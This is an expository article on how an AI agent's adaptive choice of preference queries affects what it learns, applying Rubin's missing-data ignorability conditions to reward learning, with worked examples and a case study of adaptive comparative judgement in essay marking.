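# When an AI's choice of questions biases what it learns about human preferences

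## What is missing when an agent learns preferences by asking?

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking. Market researchers have long done this through conjoint analysis, in which they show shoppers several versions of a product and note which one they pick. A program can also ask a person a series of questions and infer from the answers what they would choose in cases it didn't ask about. AI researchers call this reward learning when the result is a function that assigns a number to every outcome and a machine then acts to make that number high. Developers use reward learning to train chatbots, and roboticists use it for behaviour that nobody knows how to write down as a formula.

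Asking questions takes time and money, so the learning program (the agent) often chooses what to ask next, about which situation, and whom to ask. The data then lack the answers it chose not to seek, and it often made that choice based on earlier answers. Statisticians have studied missing data for decades, mostly in surveys and medical trials, and their theory applies here too. It distinguishes cases where an analyst can ignore how the gaps arose from cases where the gaps distort the result.

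### From answers to scores

A query is one question put to a person, the respondent, who usually chooses between two options. In *Bayes-Optimal Entropy Pursuit for Active Choice-Based Preference Learning*, Pallone, Frazier and Henderson (2017) prefer such choices to ratings or full rankings, because picking a favourite is natural and gives a more robust measurement. The context is either the situation the query refers to or the one in which the respondent answers it.

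To get from answers to preferences, an analyst needs a response model, that is, an assumption about how probable each answer is, given the query and the unknown preferences. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every option a score. If option A has score a and option B has score b, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b))).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding five points to every score doesn't change it. Comparisons can therefore never reveal absolute scores, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, their statistical review of the field.

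The likelihood is the probability that the response model assigns to the answers received, viewed as a function of the unknown scores. Suppose a respondent compares A with B ten times and picks A seven times. If p is the probability of picking A, the likelihood is proportional to p⁷(1 − p)³. It peaks at p = 0.7, which corresponds to A scoring about 0.85 points higher than B. With many options, the analyst multiplies one factor per answer and looks for the scores that make the product largest.

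A Bayesian analyst starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the possible preferences before any answers arrive. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling the result to sum to one gives the posterior, the distribution after the answers. Suppose A either leads or trails B by one point, with equal prior probability. If the person chooses A once, the probability that A leads rises from 0.5 to 0.73, and a second choice of A raises it to 0.88. Each posterior serves as the prior for the next query, so the agent can update after every answer.

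The agent also needs a target population, which is the mix of people and contexts for which its preference estimate should hold. Liu and colleagues regard the choice of target as the central statistical problem when respondents differ: an average over everyone, an estimate for one subgroup, a separate estimate for each person and a robust compromise are all defensible, and they can give different results. The choice matters even with a single user, who may want different things in different contexts.

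### Choosing the next query

The selection rule is the procedure, fixed or adaptive, by which the agent picks the next query, context or respondent. In active query selection, the agent picks whatever it expects to be most informative. The standard measure is expected information gain. It relies on entropy, written H, a measure of uncertainty in bits: a yes-or-no question has an entropy of one bit when both answers are equally probable and zero when the answer is certain. For a query q,

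EIG(q) = H(answer to q | h) − E[H(answer to q | θ)],

where h is the recorded history (the earlier queries, answers and other data available to the analyst), θ stands for the preferences, and E averages over the current posterior. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) traces the criterion to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley and gives an equivalent reading: it is the amount by which the answer should reduce uncertainty about θ.

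The subtraction is meant to screen out noise. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game of 20 Questions in which a language model has to guess a famous person. It has already learned that the person is male and was born in the 20th century. The figures are illustrative.

| Candidate question | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty that would remain if the person were known | Expected gain |
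|---|---|---|---|
| Born in the 19th century? | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| An artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Prefers thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

A player could do little better than guess the answer to the question about heavy metal, but that would be true even if they knew the person's name, so the answer would teach them almost nothing. The question about Europe splits the remaining candidates roughly in half, and the answer is clear for most of them.

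The gain from a query also depends on the answers the agent already has. In the two-hypothesis example above, the first comparison of A with B has a gain of 0.16 bits. After two answers in favour of A, a third comparison has a gain of only 0.07 bits, and an agent that maximises information gain will probably ask about something else. If the two answers had disagreed, the posterior would be back at 0.5 and the gain would again be 0.16 bits. The answers so far therefore affect which answers the agent collects next.

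A search for a threshold shows why this saves answers. If a traveller's highest acceptable fare is a whole number of dollars from 1 to 1,024, ten yes-or-no questions will find it, provided that the answers are consistent and each question halves the remaining range. If the agent asked about random fares instead, it could have predicted most of the answers. The same principle applies to human answers, although they are noisier. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the information in one comparison is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one option is preferred. This is 0.25 for an even match and less than 0.05 when one side wins 95% of the time. Stanford's course slides, *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, put the possible saving at 80% of annotation cost.

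A selection rule can be efficient without being adaptive. In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) compute a probability for each question in advance, and the agent then draws its queries at random with those probabilities. They describe a pool in which only one question gives any information about a certain feature. If the pool holds 1,000 questions, an agent that picks uniformly asks the useful one about once in 1,000 queries, while their criterion would assign it half of all queries. This greatly improves precision, but it also makes the mix of questions asked very different from the mix in the pool.

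Experiments mostly confirm the saving when the aim is to learn something specific about one person or thing. Choudhury and colleagues raised the success rate in 20 Questions by an average of 37.4 percentage points over prompting the model to ask. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2026) needed fewer queries than random selection to fit an image generator to a user's taste, though their "users" were synthetic models and a language model standing in for a person.

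Choosing questions actively has more mixed results when the answers are used to train a language model. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) matched or beat fixed datasets with as little as one-sixth of the annotations by choosing pairs of responses with a large predicted gap in quality. In the same study, choosing the most uncertain pairs improved the trained model by an average of 0.016 across four benchmarks, compared with 0.046 for random pairs. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested an uncertainty-based rule on models of up to 7 billion parameters and found no consistent advantage over random selection, although each cycle took about 20 times as long. AI judges supplied the labels in both studies, so the results are more relevant to what makes good training data than to how quickly an agent can learn what a human respondent wants.

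### How developers pick queries, contexts and annotators

Language-model developers collect preferences on a large scale through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Liu and colleagues describe the standard sequence. Developers first fine-tune a model on examples of good responses. Annotators then compare pairs of the model's responses, and the developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, typically with the Bradley-Terry formula. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model. Here the prompt is the context, the pair of responses is the query, and the annotator is the respondent.

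Each of the three involves a choice. Prompts often come from users, who then judge the responses to their own questions. Pairs of responses may be random, or developers may pick them using one of two kinds of rule that the review describes. Optimal design selects a whole batch of pairs to maximise the total information about the reward model. Uncertainty-based selection scores each available comparison by a measure such as expected information gain and picks the best.

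An agent can also optimise which annotators it asks. Some methods give annotator j a reliability parameter βⱼ that multiplies the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula. If the better response's true score is one point higher, an annotator with β = 2 picks it 88% of the time and one with β = 0.5 only 62% of the time. An agent that looks for the most useful respondent will then query some people far more than others. Liu and colleagues also cite work on choosing the prompt, the response pair and the annotator jointly.

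The review warns that ignoring differences among annotators can bias the reward model and leave the finished system poorly matched to its target population. The PRISM dataset, for example, keeps these differences visible by recording demographic details for each of its 1,500 participants, and it covers 75 countries and 21 language models. The choice of queries can matter in a similar way. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this choice can shift the mix of comparisons and expose errors in an AI judge that developers had already calibrated against trusted data.

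### A table with most of its cells blank

The answers an agent could collect form a table with a cell for every combination of respondent, query and context. Each cell holds the answer that person would give to that query in that context. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) sets up the problem this way, borrowing the idea of potential outcomes from causal inference. In a medical example, each patient has one outcome with a treatment and another without it, and the doctor sees only one of them. Similarly, each person has a potential answer to every prompt and every pair of responses, but the agent sees only the answers to what it asked.

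The table is very large even for a modest study. Ten candidate responses to a prompt make 45 pairs, so with 1,000 prompts and 1,500 respondents the table has 67.5 million cells. If every respondent answers 50 queries, the agent observes 75,000 cells, or one in 900. It has to infer the rest from the response model, which lets an answer in one cell count as evidence about others.

Let Y be the answer in a cell, and let R equal 1 if the agent asked for it and 0 if it did not. The data consist of R for every cell and Y wherever R = 1. In an ordinary survey, gaps appear mainly because people refuse or forget to answer. Here the agent sets R itself. One advantage is that the rule behind the gaps is software, so its designer can in principle write it down exactly. It then matters a great deal whether the answers are missing at random, meaning that the gaps do not depend on the missing answers once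 the recorded data are taken into account.

A gap in what an agent knows about a person's preferences can do great harm, but only if a decision depends on it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is setting up an agent to buy plane tickets. She would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the agent's reward function until it picks the right ticket from a practice set, a $7 nonstop flight, and considers the job done. The agent never wrongly picked an overnight flight during practice, so she didn't think to penalise one, and it later buys her a cheap overnight ticket. The paper proposes an agent that looks for such gaps. It offers Alice two reward functions, one that would buy a $6 overnight flight and another that would buy an $8 daytime flight, and her choice shows how much she minds flying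 at night. In simulated flight shopping, queries that the agent selected this way clearly outperformed random ones. An agent that chooses its questions can therefore learn the missing preference that matters, as long as its model includes the relevant feature.

### The assistant and the short replies

Preferences can depend heavily on context. For example, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar observe that the ideal conciseness of a reply differs between tasks, and that people want summaries to be tighter than creative writing. A reward model that scores length the same way for every task will score it incorrectly for at least one of them.

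Suppose an assistant has to estimate the share of occasions on which its single user prefers a short reply to a long one. Its only query is "short or long?", and it can ask this in two contexts, work and leisure. The user prefers the short reply on 90% of occasions at work and 30% in leisure. The assistant doesn't know either figure and can learn about them only by asking. Its selection rule determines on which occasions it asks.

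The target population is all of the user's occasions, and work and leisure are equally common among them. Out of 1,000 occasions, 500 fall at work, where the user prefers the short reply 450 times, and 500 fall in leisure, where the user prefers it 150 times. The share that the assistant should report is therefore

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60.

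## When can the choice of questions be ignored?

The assistant cannot ask on all 1,000 occasions. Suppose it asks on ten, eight at work and two in leisure, and the user picks the short reply seven times at work and once in leisure. An analyst estimating the user's preferences from these answers may or may not need to know why the assistant asked four times as many questions at work. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst does not need to know this, and statisticians still start from his conditions.

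### Rubin's conditions

Rubin's theory has one set of unknowns, θ, for the data (here the user's preferences) and another, φ, for the process that leaves cells of the table blank (here the selection rule). A full analysis models both. Little, Rubin and Zangeneh (2017), in *Conditions for ignoring the missing-data mechanism in likelihood inferences for parameter subsets*, point out that this can be hard and that the data often contain little information about φ. Ignoring the process means analysing the answers as if someone had fixed the pattern of gaps in advance. The analyst still has to allow for the missing answers, and Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, worry that practitioners take "ignorable" to mean they can forget about them.

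For likelihood and Bayesian inference, Rubin requires the missing answers to be missing at random, meaning that, given the answers the analyst has, the probability of the gaps that occurred is the same whatever the missing answers are. Rubin also requires the parameters to be distinct, which Little and colleagues explain as having no ties, before the data arrive, between the parameters of the user's preferences (θ) and those of the rule that chooses the questions (φ). Knowing how the rule works would then give the analyst no information about what the user wants.

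The conditions are stricter for sampling-distribution inference, which includes confidence intervals and statements about bias. It concerns how an estimate would vary if someone repeated the whole study many times. The missing answers must again be missing at random, but the data must also be "observed at random", meaning that the probability of the pattern of missing answers does not depend on the observed answers either. Even then, the imagined repeats generally share the pattern that occurred, so each would have eight queries at work and two in leisure. An agent that chooses questions based on earlier answers violates the extra condition by design, and its estimates can be biased over many repeats even when each posterior is correct.

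### Three kinds of gap

Answers are missing completely at random if the gaps have nothing to do with any answer, known or unknown. This would be true if the assistant tossed a coin on every occasion to decide whether to ask. A designer who schedules eight queries at work and two in leisure also ignores the answers, but makes the chance of a query depend on the context. Seaman and colleagues report that some statisticians call this "covariate-dependent" missingness completely at random, where a covariate is a recorded characteristic such as the context.

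When answers are missing at random, which ones are missing may depend on anything in the record. For example, the assistant could keep asking in one context until the user picks the long reply, then switch to the other context. Its choices then depend heavily on the user's answers, but only on those it has already recorded.

Answers are missing not at random if the gaps depend on the missing answers even after accounting for the record. Suppose the user tends to dismiss the question when in a hurry, which is also when they want a short reply. At work, they answer half the time when they want a short reply and every time when they want a long one. If the assistant asks 100 times at work and the user wants a short reply on 90 of those occasions, it gets 45 answers favoring short replies and ten favoring long ones. The observed share favoring short replies is 45 out of 55, or 0.82, while the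 true share is 0.90. Asking more often would not help, because the user would still tend to dismiss the question when they want a short reply.

The designer controls which questions the assistant asks but not which ones the user answers, and cannot show from the data alone that the user would have answered the dismissed questions the same way as the others.

### Why the selection terms cancel

Rubin's condition concerns the finished pattern of gaps. An agent creates that pattern one query at a time, so it is easier to follow its choices in order. Let qₜ be query number t, including its context and respondent. Let yₜ be the answer and hₜ the recorded history once that answer has arrived. The probability of the whole session is a product with two terms for each query:

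p(all queries and answers | θ, φ) = ∏ₜ p(qₜ | hₜ₋₁, θ, φ) × p(yₜ | qₜ, hₜ₋₁, θ, φ).

So far this is just the chain rule of probability, and it holds for any process. The next step uses a fact about the agent: it has no direct access to θ. It picks the query from the recorded history, perhaps with the help of a random number, so the selection term becomes p(qₜ | hₜ₋₁, φ). The answer term becomes simpler too. If the user's answer depends only on the query and their preferences, and not on earlier queries or on the settings of the rule, it is p(yₜ | qₜ, θ). Collecting the terms of each type gives

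p(all queries and answers | θ, φ) = [∏ₜ p(qₜ | hₜ₋₁, φ)] × [∏ₜ p(yₜ | qₜ, θ)] = S(φ) × L(θ).

L(θ) is the likelihood that the analyst would have used if someone had fixed the queries in advance. S(φ) contains everything about the selection and no preference parameter. A Bayesian with independent priors for θ and φ multiplies by both priors and averages over φ, which turns S(φ) into a constant C. The posterior is then

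p(θ | data) = C p(θ) L(θ) / ∫ C p(θ′) L(θ′) dθ′.

C appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. It also cancels from the likelihood ratio for any two values of θ, and likelihood inference uses only these ratios.

This derivation agrees with Rubin's condition on the whole table. Changing the answer in a cell that the agent never opened would not change any selection term, so the pattern of gaps would be exactly as probable as before. The same reasoning covers the decision to stop, because an agent that ends the session once its posterior is narrow enough is also choosing based on the recorded history.

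*Does Adaptive Testing Violate Local Independence?* (Mislevy and Chang, 1998) obtains the same two factors for computerised adaptive tests, which choose each exercise according to the student's answers so far. Test theory assumes that a student's answers are independent once their ability is fixed. The usual statement of this assumption seemed to give the wrong probabilities for adaptive tests. The paper resolves this by writing the selection as a separate factor that does not depend on ability.

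Commenges and Gégout-Petit give a medical example in *Likelihood inference for incompletely observed stochastic processes*. A doctor measures an HIV patient's count of CD4 immune cells at each visit and uses the counts so far to set the date of the next one. The dates depend on the patient's health, but an analyst can ignore how the doctor chose them. Commenges and Gégout-Petit prove more generally that selection is ignorable whenever the observed history fully determines what is selected next.

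Farewell, Daniel and Seaman (2018), in *Missing at random*, call the step-by-step condition "sequential missingness at random". They suspect that analysts who thought through the causes of their missing data step by step would more often find ignorability implausible. That worry is reasonable when patients drop out of a trial for reasons the trial may not record. Ignorability is much easier to justify for an agent's choice of queries, because the designer can make the program log everything it uses to choose them.

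### What the derivation assumes

The argument needs four premises, and each does a different job.

1. The rule uses only the recorded history and independent random numbers. This removes θ from the selection term. It fails if the assistant asks more often when the user sounds impatient and keeps no record of their tone. *Violations of ignorability in computerized adaptive testing* (2006) covers a less obvious case, in which students may go back and revise their answers. The final record then no longer holds the answers that determined the choice of exercises.

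2. The parameters of the rule and those of the preferences are distinct. This lets the analyst treat C as a constant. It fails if a designer who already knows what the user likes sets up the rule accordingly, and the analyst then treats the settings as uninformative.

3. The response model is right. The cancellation itself is algebra and works with any response model, but if the model is wrong then L(θ) is the wrong function, and the choice of queries can affect how far the estimate is from the truth.

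4. Asking does not alter later answers. This is why the answer term can leave out the history. A user who gets tired of the question and starts to pick "short" every time would violate it.

### The ten answers under two rules

Let w be the probability that the user picks the short reply at work and v the probability that they pick it in leisure. The analyst gives each rate a uniform prior, so that every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible at first. Seven short replies out of eight and one out of two give the likelihood

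L(w, v) = w⁷(1 − w) × v(1 − v).

With a uniform prior, the posterior mean of a rate is the number of short replies plus one, divided by the number of queries plus two. This gives 8/10 = 0.8 for work and 2/4 = 0.5 for leisure. The two contexts are equally common in the target population, so the estimated overall share is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65.

The assistant could have arrived at its queries in two ways. In the first, the designer planned eight queries at work and two in leisure. In the second, the assistant used the earlier rule, staying in a context after a short reply and switching after a long one. It started at work and received seven short replies, then a long one. It moved to leisure, received a short reply and then a long one, and stopped after ten queries. The answers and L(w, v) are the same in both cases.

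Adding randomness to the adaptive rule does not matter either. Suppose the assistant tosses a fair coin to pick the first context, then follows the stay-or-switch rule with probability 0.8 and does the opposite with probability 0.2. If it follows the rule every time, the selection terms multiply to 0.5 × 0.8⁹ = 0.067. The table compares the user's true rates with the posterior means.

| Candidate rates (work, leisure) | Probability under the planned split | Probability under the randomised adaptive rule |
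|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.01004 | 0.000674 |
| 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.01049 | 0.000704 |
| Ratio of the two | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The adaptive rule makes this session much less probable, but by the same factor for every candidate. This leaves the likelihood ratios, and therefore the posterior, unchanged.

The estimate of 0.65 differs from the true share of 0.60 because ten answers are few and the uniform priors pull both rates towards one half. Both sources of error are present under either rule. The analyst still has to keep the contexts separate. Pooling the ten answers would give eight short replies out of ten, or 0.80, because most of the answers came from work. Ignoring the selection rule therefore does not mean ignoring the variables it used.

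### An agent that acts on its beliefs

An agent that picks the most informative query bases its choice on its current estimate of the user's preferences. This can look like a violation of the conditions, because the choice is related to what the agent is trying to learn. *The Effect of Nonignorable Missing Data in Computerized Adaptive Test* (2014) takes this view of adaptive tests, classifying their missing answers as missing not at random on the grounds that they are related to the student's ability, which nobody can observe directly.

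Under the stay-or-switch rule, a user who picks the short reply at work 90% of the time will receive an average of ten queries there before the assistant first moves on, while a user who picks it half the time will receive an average of two. The number of queries at work is therefore evidence about w. But the answers already contain that evidence, because the assistant stayed for eight queries only because the user picked the short reply seven times and then the long one. Once the likelihood includes those answers, the number of queries adds no information about w.

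The same is true when an agent chooses questions based on its beliefs, because it computes those beliefs from the record. Suppose the assistant always asks in the context where its posterior has the larger variance. After the ten answers, the variance is about 0.015 for work and 0.050 for leisure, so it asks in leisure next. With the same priors and the same ten answers, it would make the same choice even if the user's true leisure rate were 0.7 instead of 0.3. If the agent's initial beliefs came from another source, such as a profile of the user, the record must include that source too.

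van Rijn, Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusted Residuals for Evaluating Conditional Independence in IRT Models*, cite a 1996 theorem by Mislevy and Wu, according to which the missing answers in adaptive tests are missing at random but not completely at random. This is the better classification under Rubin's definition, which asks whether the gaps depend on missing answers after the analyst has taken the recorded ones into account. A link with ability is not enough to break it.

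Trying to correct for ignorable selection can even do harm. Van Rijn and colleagues describe a small test in which every student starts with exercise A. Students who get it wrong then receive an easy exercise B, and those who get it right receive a hard exercise C. Every student who saw C therefore got A right. If an analyst tried to allow for the selection by fitting a separate model to these students, they would conclude that A was too easy for anyone to fail.

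### Disagreements about the definitions

Statisticians have used "missing at random" in two senses, which Seaman and colleagues call realised and everywhere missing at random. The realised version requires the condition to hold only for the gaps and answers that occurred, while the everywhere version requires it for every pattern of gaps and every set of answers that could have occurred. Rubin's 1976 definition was the realised one, but most later authors have meant the everywhere version, and several cited Rubin for it.

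The difference matters if a rule has a faulty branch. Suppose the assistant chooses its queries based on the record if the first answer is "short". If the first answer is "long", it lets the user decide when to answer, and the user does so only when they want a long reply. In the session above the first answer was "short", so the faulty branch never ran. The data are realised missing at random, and a Bayesian can ignore the selection. They are not everywhere missing at random, because one session in ten would begin with a long reply at work and run the faulty branch. Anyone who wants to know how the estimate performs over many sessions has to account for those sessions too.

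Seaman and colleagues describe an exchange of letters in which this ambiguity led two statisticians to opposite conclusions. Daniel Heitjan imagined a study in which no measurements were missing, although each could have gone missing with a probability that depended on its value. He called the data missing at random because there were no missing values for the pattern to depend on. Peter Diggle disagreed because the process could have produced gaps that depended on the missing values. Each was right under his own definition, and *Clarifying missing at random and related definitions* (Mealli and Rubin, 2015) later proposed the name "missing always at random" for Diggle's stricter definition, which describes the process.

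The realised condition and distinct parameters are enough for Bayesian and likelihood inference. Seaman and colleagues point out that most statistical practice also makes claims about repeated samples, and that methods which ignore the gaps are guaranteed to be valid for those claims only under the everywhere condition. An agent's designer can often satisfy both conditions by checking every branch of the selection code, including those that a particular session never reached.

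The usual notation has also caused trouble. Textbooks often write the condition as P(M | Y) = P(M | Y_obs), where M is the pattern of gaps, Y the full set of answers and Y_obs the observed ones. Read literally, this makes little sense, because the observed answers already show how many cells the agent opened. Farewell and colleagues instead fix one possible pattern m at a time and require P(M = m | Y) = P(M = m | Yₘ), where Yₘ holds the answers the analyst would have under that pattern. Like Mealli and Rubin, they stress that the condition is not a statement about conditional independence, although people often describe it as one.

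Rubin's conditions are not always necessary for ignoring the process. Rubin (1975), a research bulletin also titled *Inference and Missing Data*, says that ignoring it was generally appropriate "if and only if" they held. The 1976 article calls them the weakest general conditions under which ignoring the process always leads to correct inferences, while Little and colleagues describe them as sufficient but not always necessary. The last two statements are compatible because no weaker condition protects every analysis, but the effect of the gaps may happen to cancel out in a particular model. Little (2021), in *Missing Data Assumptions*, gives an example in which an analyst can ignore the process even though the data are not missing at random. Seaman and colleagues show that such exceptions disappear when the parameters are distinct and the model for the missing answers is rich enough in a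 technical sense.

Galati (2019), in *A conundrum of the standard conditions for ignorability*, argues that distinct parameters are unnecessary. He imagines two statisticians who analyse the same data with the same model and assumptions about how the data arose. They get identical estimates, yet under the standard conditions one analysis can be valid and the other invalid. The only possible difference is the model of the missing data that each has in mind, which neither of them uses. Galati instead starts from the true process that determines which data are missing, even if nobody knows what it is. If the data are missing at random under that process, the probability of the observed pattern of missing data is a single unknown number, which drops out of the likelihood.

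The argument is convincing when one fixed process produced all the gaps, but it assumes that two people with the same data cannot have different probabilities of responding, which Galati finds implicit in Rubin's approach. Suppose an app has 200 users. Half, the first group, prefer short replies on 90% of occasions, and the other half on 30%. Each user chooses how often the app may ask. Users in the first group allow it on 20% of occasions and users in the second on 60%, and the app picks occasions at random within these limits. On a given occasion it asks 20 users from the first group and 60 from the second, and 18 of those asked in each group pick the short reply. A user who has just picked the short reply is thus equally likely to belong to either group, but an analyst who ignored the selection would put the probability of the first group at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75.

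Here the limits carry information about preferences, so the parameters are not distinct. Galati's assumption fails too, because two users who both want a short reply on this occasion can have different chances of receiving the question. Even without the requirement of distinct parameters, the analyst would still have to look for a link between limits and preferences. If the app records each user's limit, the analyst can include it in the model as evidence about preferences. When a designer writes a single rule without knowing anything about the user, φ is a known setting with no link to θ, and the selection is ignorable on either account.

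## Does an ignorable choice guarantee unbiased estimates and honest error bars?

Even when the choice of questions is ignorable, an estimate can be too high or too low on average over many sessions, and a 95% confidence interval can contain the truth less than 95% of the time. The bias can appear with only one user and at most two questions.

### Asking again only after a "no"

The assistant asks its user, "Do you want a short reply?" It stops if the user says yes, and otherwise asks once more on another occasion and then stops. This rule depends only on recorded answers, so it meets Rubin's conditions. The user wants a short reply on half of all occasions. The table shows the share of "yes" answers and the posterior mean under a uniform prior for each of the three possible sessions.

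| Answers | Probability | Observed share of "yes" | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| no, yes | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| no, no | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Average over sessions | | 0.625 | 0.52 |

The observed share, which is also the maximum likelihood estimate, averages 0.625 when the truth is 0.5.

The excess comes from calculating each user's share of "yes" answers and then averaging the shares. Among 1,000 users with this same rate, 500 say yes to the first question. The other 500 get a second question, and 250 of them say yes. That makes 750 "yes" answers to 1,500 questions, exactly half, so the pooled answers are not biased. Averaging by user gives a one-question session as much weight as a two-question session, and every one-question session ended because the answer was yes.

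An identity in Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, implies a general formula for this:

bias = −Cov(number of answers, observed share) / (expected number of answers).

Here the covariance is −0.1875 and the expected number of answers is 1.5, which gives a bias of +0.125. The sign of the bias depends on the rule. If the assistant asked again only after a "yes", the share would average 0.375. *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (2019) credits David Cox with a 1952 formula that approximates the bias after a sequential test.

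### What Bayesian calibration promises

The posterior means in the table average 0.52 for this user, which is also slightly too high. A Bayesian analyst would not regard this as an error, because a posterior is guaranteed to be calibrated, not to be unbiased for each user. Calibration means that if users' rates follow the prior, the true rates among all sessions that lead to the same posterior are distributed according to that posterior. For example, imagine 1,200 users whose rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, matching the uniform prior. On average, 600 of them say yes at once, 200 say no and then yes, and 400 say no twice. The average true rates in these groups are 2/3, 1/2 and 1/4, exactly the posterior means. Averaged over the whole prior, the posterior means come to exactly 0.5, which is also the average true rate.

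A calibrated estimate can still be wrong on average for users with a particular rate. Under the ask-again rule, the posterior mean averages 0.31 for users with a rate of 0.1 and 0.65 for users with a rate of 0.9. Most of this bias comes from the prior, which pulls estimates towards the middle. Even if everyone were asked two questions, the averages would be 0.30 and 0.70.

*Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) describes a 2014 test of calibration in which the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder simulated 40,000 experiments, stopping each one when the posterior odds reached 10 to 1 for either of two hypotheses or after 25 observations. The odds remained calibrated, as they had with a fixed sample size, and Rouder concluded that stopping early is no problem for Bayesians. The 2017 paper accepts his conclusion for purely subjective priors, which express what the analyst really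 believes, and for one other class of priors, but not for all the kinds it considers. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) points out that one would like calibration to hold under a whole range of possible truths, not just on average over a prior that may not fully reflect anyone's beliefs.

The two guarantees can differ sharply under an extreme stopping rule. Suppose the assistant keeps asking until its 95% posterior interval excludes 0.5. If the user's rate is exactly 0.5, random fluctuations will eventually push the interval off that value, although this may take a very long time, so every session with such a user ends with an interval that misses the truth. Averaged over the uniform prior, the intervals still contain the truth 95% of the time, because that prior gives zero probability to a rate of exactly 0.5. An analyst who thinks some users really are indifferent should use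 a prior that gives that rate a positive probability.

### Comparing essays instead of marking them

The same problem has come up in educational assessment. In comparative judgement, examiners look at two essays at a time and pick the better one instead of giving marks. Software then fits a Bradley-Terry model to their choices to give every essay a score. The pair is the query and the examiner is the respondent. In adaptive comparative judgement, the software pairs essays that seem similar in quality, since an even match is the most informative.

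*Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) traces the method to a project at Goldsmiths, University of London. In its main trial, 28 judges compared 357 portfolios of school design work. The first round of pairs was random. The next three matched portfolios with the same number of wins, as in the Swiss system used in chess tournaments. After that, the software paired portfolios about 0.67 points apart on the Bradley-Terry scale, so that the better one had two-to-one odds of winning. The judges compared less than 6% of the possible pairs, yet the reported reliability was 0.95, which is very high for a school examination.

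That figure is the scale separation reliability, which is meant to be the proportion of the variation in scores that reflects real differences in quality:

reliability = 1 − (average squared standard error) / (variance of the estimated scores).

In the Goldsmiths trial, the scores had a standard deviation of almost 3 and a typical standard error of 0.67. The ratio of the two was 4.45, which gives a reliability of 1 − 1/4.45² = 0.95. Anything that spreads out the scores without increasing the reported standard errors will therefore raise the reliability, even if the judges are no better at telling good work from bad.

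Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, simulated adaptive pairing on random data and obtained reliabilities above 0.8, even though there was no real quality for the scores to measure.

Kimbell's example of the method's efficiency also helps explain the inflation. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats D, then A would almost certainly beat D, so the software uses its comparisons on closer pairs. This is sensible if the judges can see real differences. If they are choosing at random, A has only an even chance against D, but the software avoids the comparison that could reveal this. If each of those three results looks like a two-to-one advantage, the Bradley-Terry model multiplies them and gives A odds of eight to one over D. Verhavert, Furlong and Bouwer (2022), in *The Accuracy and Efficiency of a Reference-Based Adaptive Selection Algorithm*, likewise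 explain that the software builds its pairs on a few unreliable early results and so becomes less likely to collect answers that contradict them.

### Pollitt's reply and a test on real essays

Alastair Pollitt, who had developed the adaptive method, objected that the simulations did not represent real data, as Hamilton and Tawn (2024) recount in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*. Real examiners do better than chance. But Pollitt used earlier adaptive studies to choose a realistic spread of quality for his own simulations, and the dispute was about whether adaptive pairing had inflated the spreads in those studies.

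Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, settled much of this with real examiners and 150 English essays by 16-year-olds. Eighteen examiners judged adaptively chosen pairs, about 14 judgements per essay, and sixteen others judged random pairs of the same essays, about 13 per essay. The first group also compared almost every possible pair among 20 of the essays, which showed how much adaptive selection had stretched the scale.

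The reported reliability with adaptive pairing was 0.97. It fell to 0.84 after correction for the stretching, compared with 0.72 for random pairing. (These are the final figures from 2019; the conference version had 0.82 and 0.70 for the last two.) The corrected value is still higher, so adaptive pairing may have brought a real gain in precision, although the two methods used different judges. The scores from random pairing nevertheless correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks, which suggests that they were at least as valid.

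Digital Assess, the company that ran the adaptive software, had also found a problem. Kimbell reports that when two teams of judges ranked the same International Baccalaureate essays, the reliability statistic was 0.95, but the two rankings correlated at only 0.64. In two earlier studies of mathematics work, the corresponding correlations were 0.86 and 0.87.

Rangel-Smith and Lynch of Digital Assess recommended in 2018 that the software keep paired items at least 1.5 to 2.5 points apart, up from 0.67. They also advised users not to trust the reliability statistic before round 15 with the smaller gap or round 12 with the larger one. RM Education, which acquired the algorithm, adopted these changes in its product RM Compare. Wider gaps reduce the information from each judgement. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a pair 0.67 points apart gives 90% of the information of an even match, a pair 1.5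 points apart gives 60%, and a pair 2.5 points apart gives 28%.

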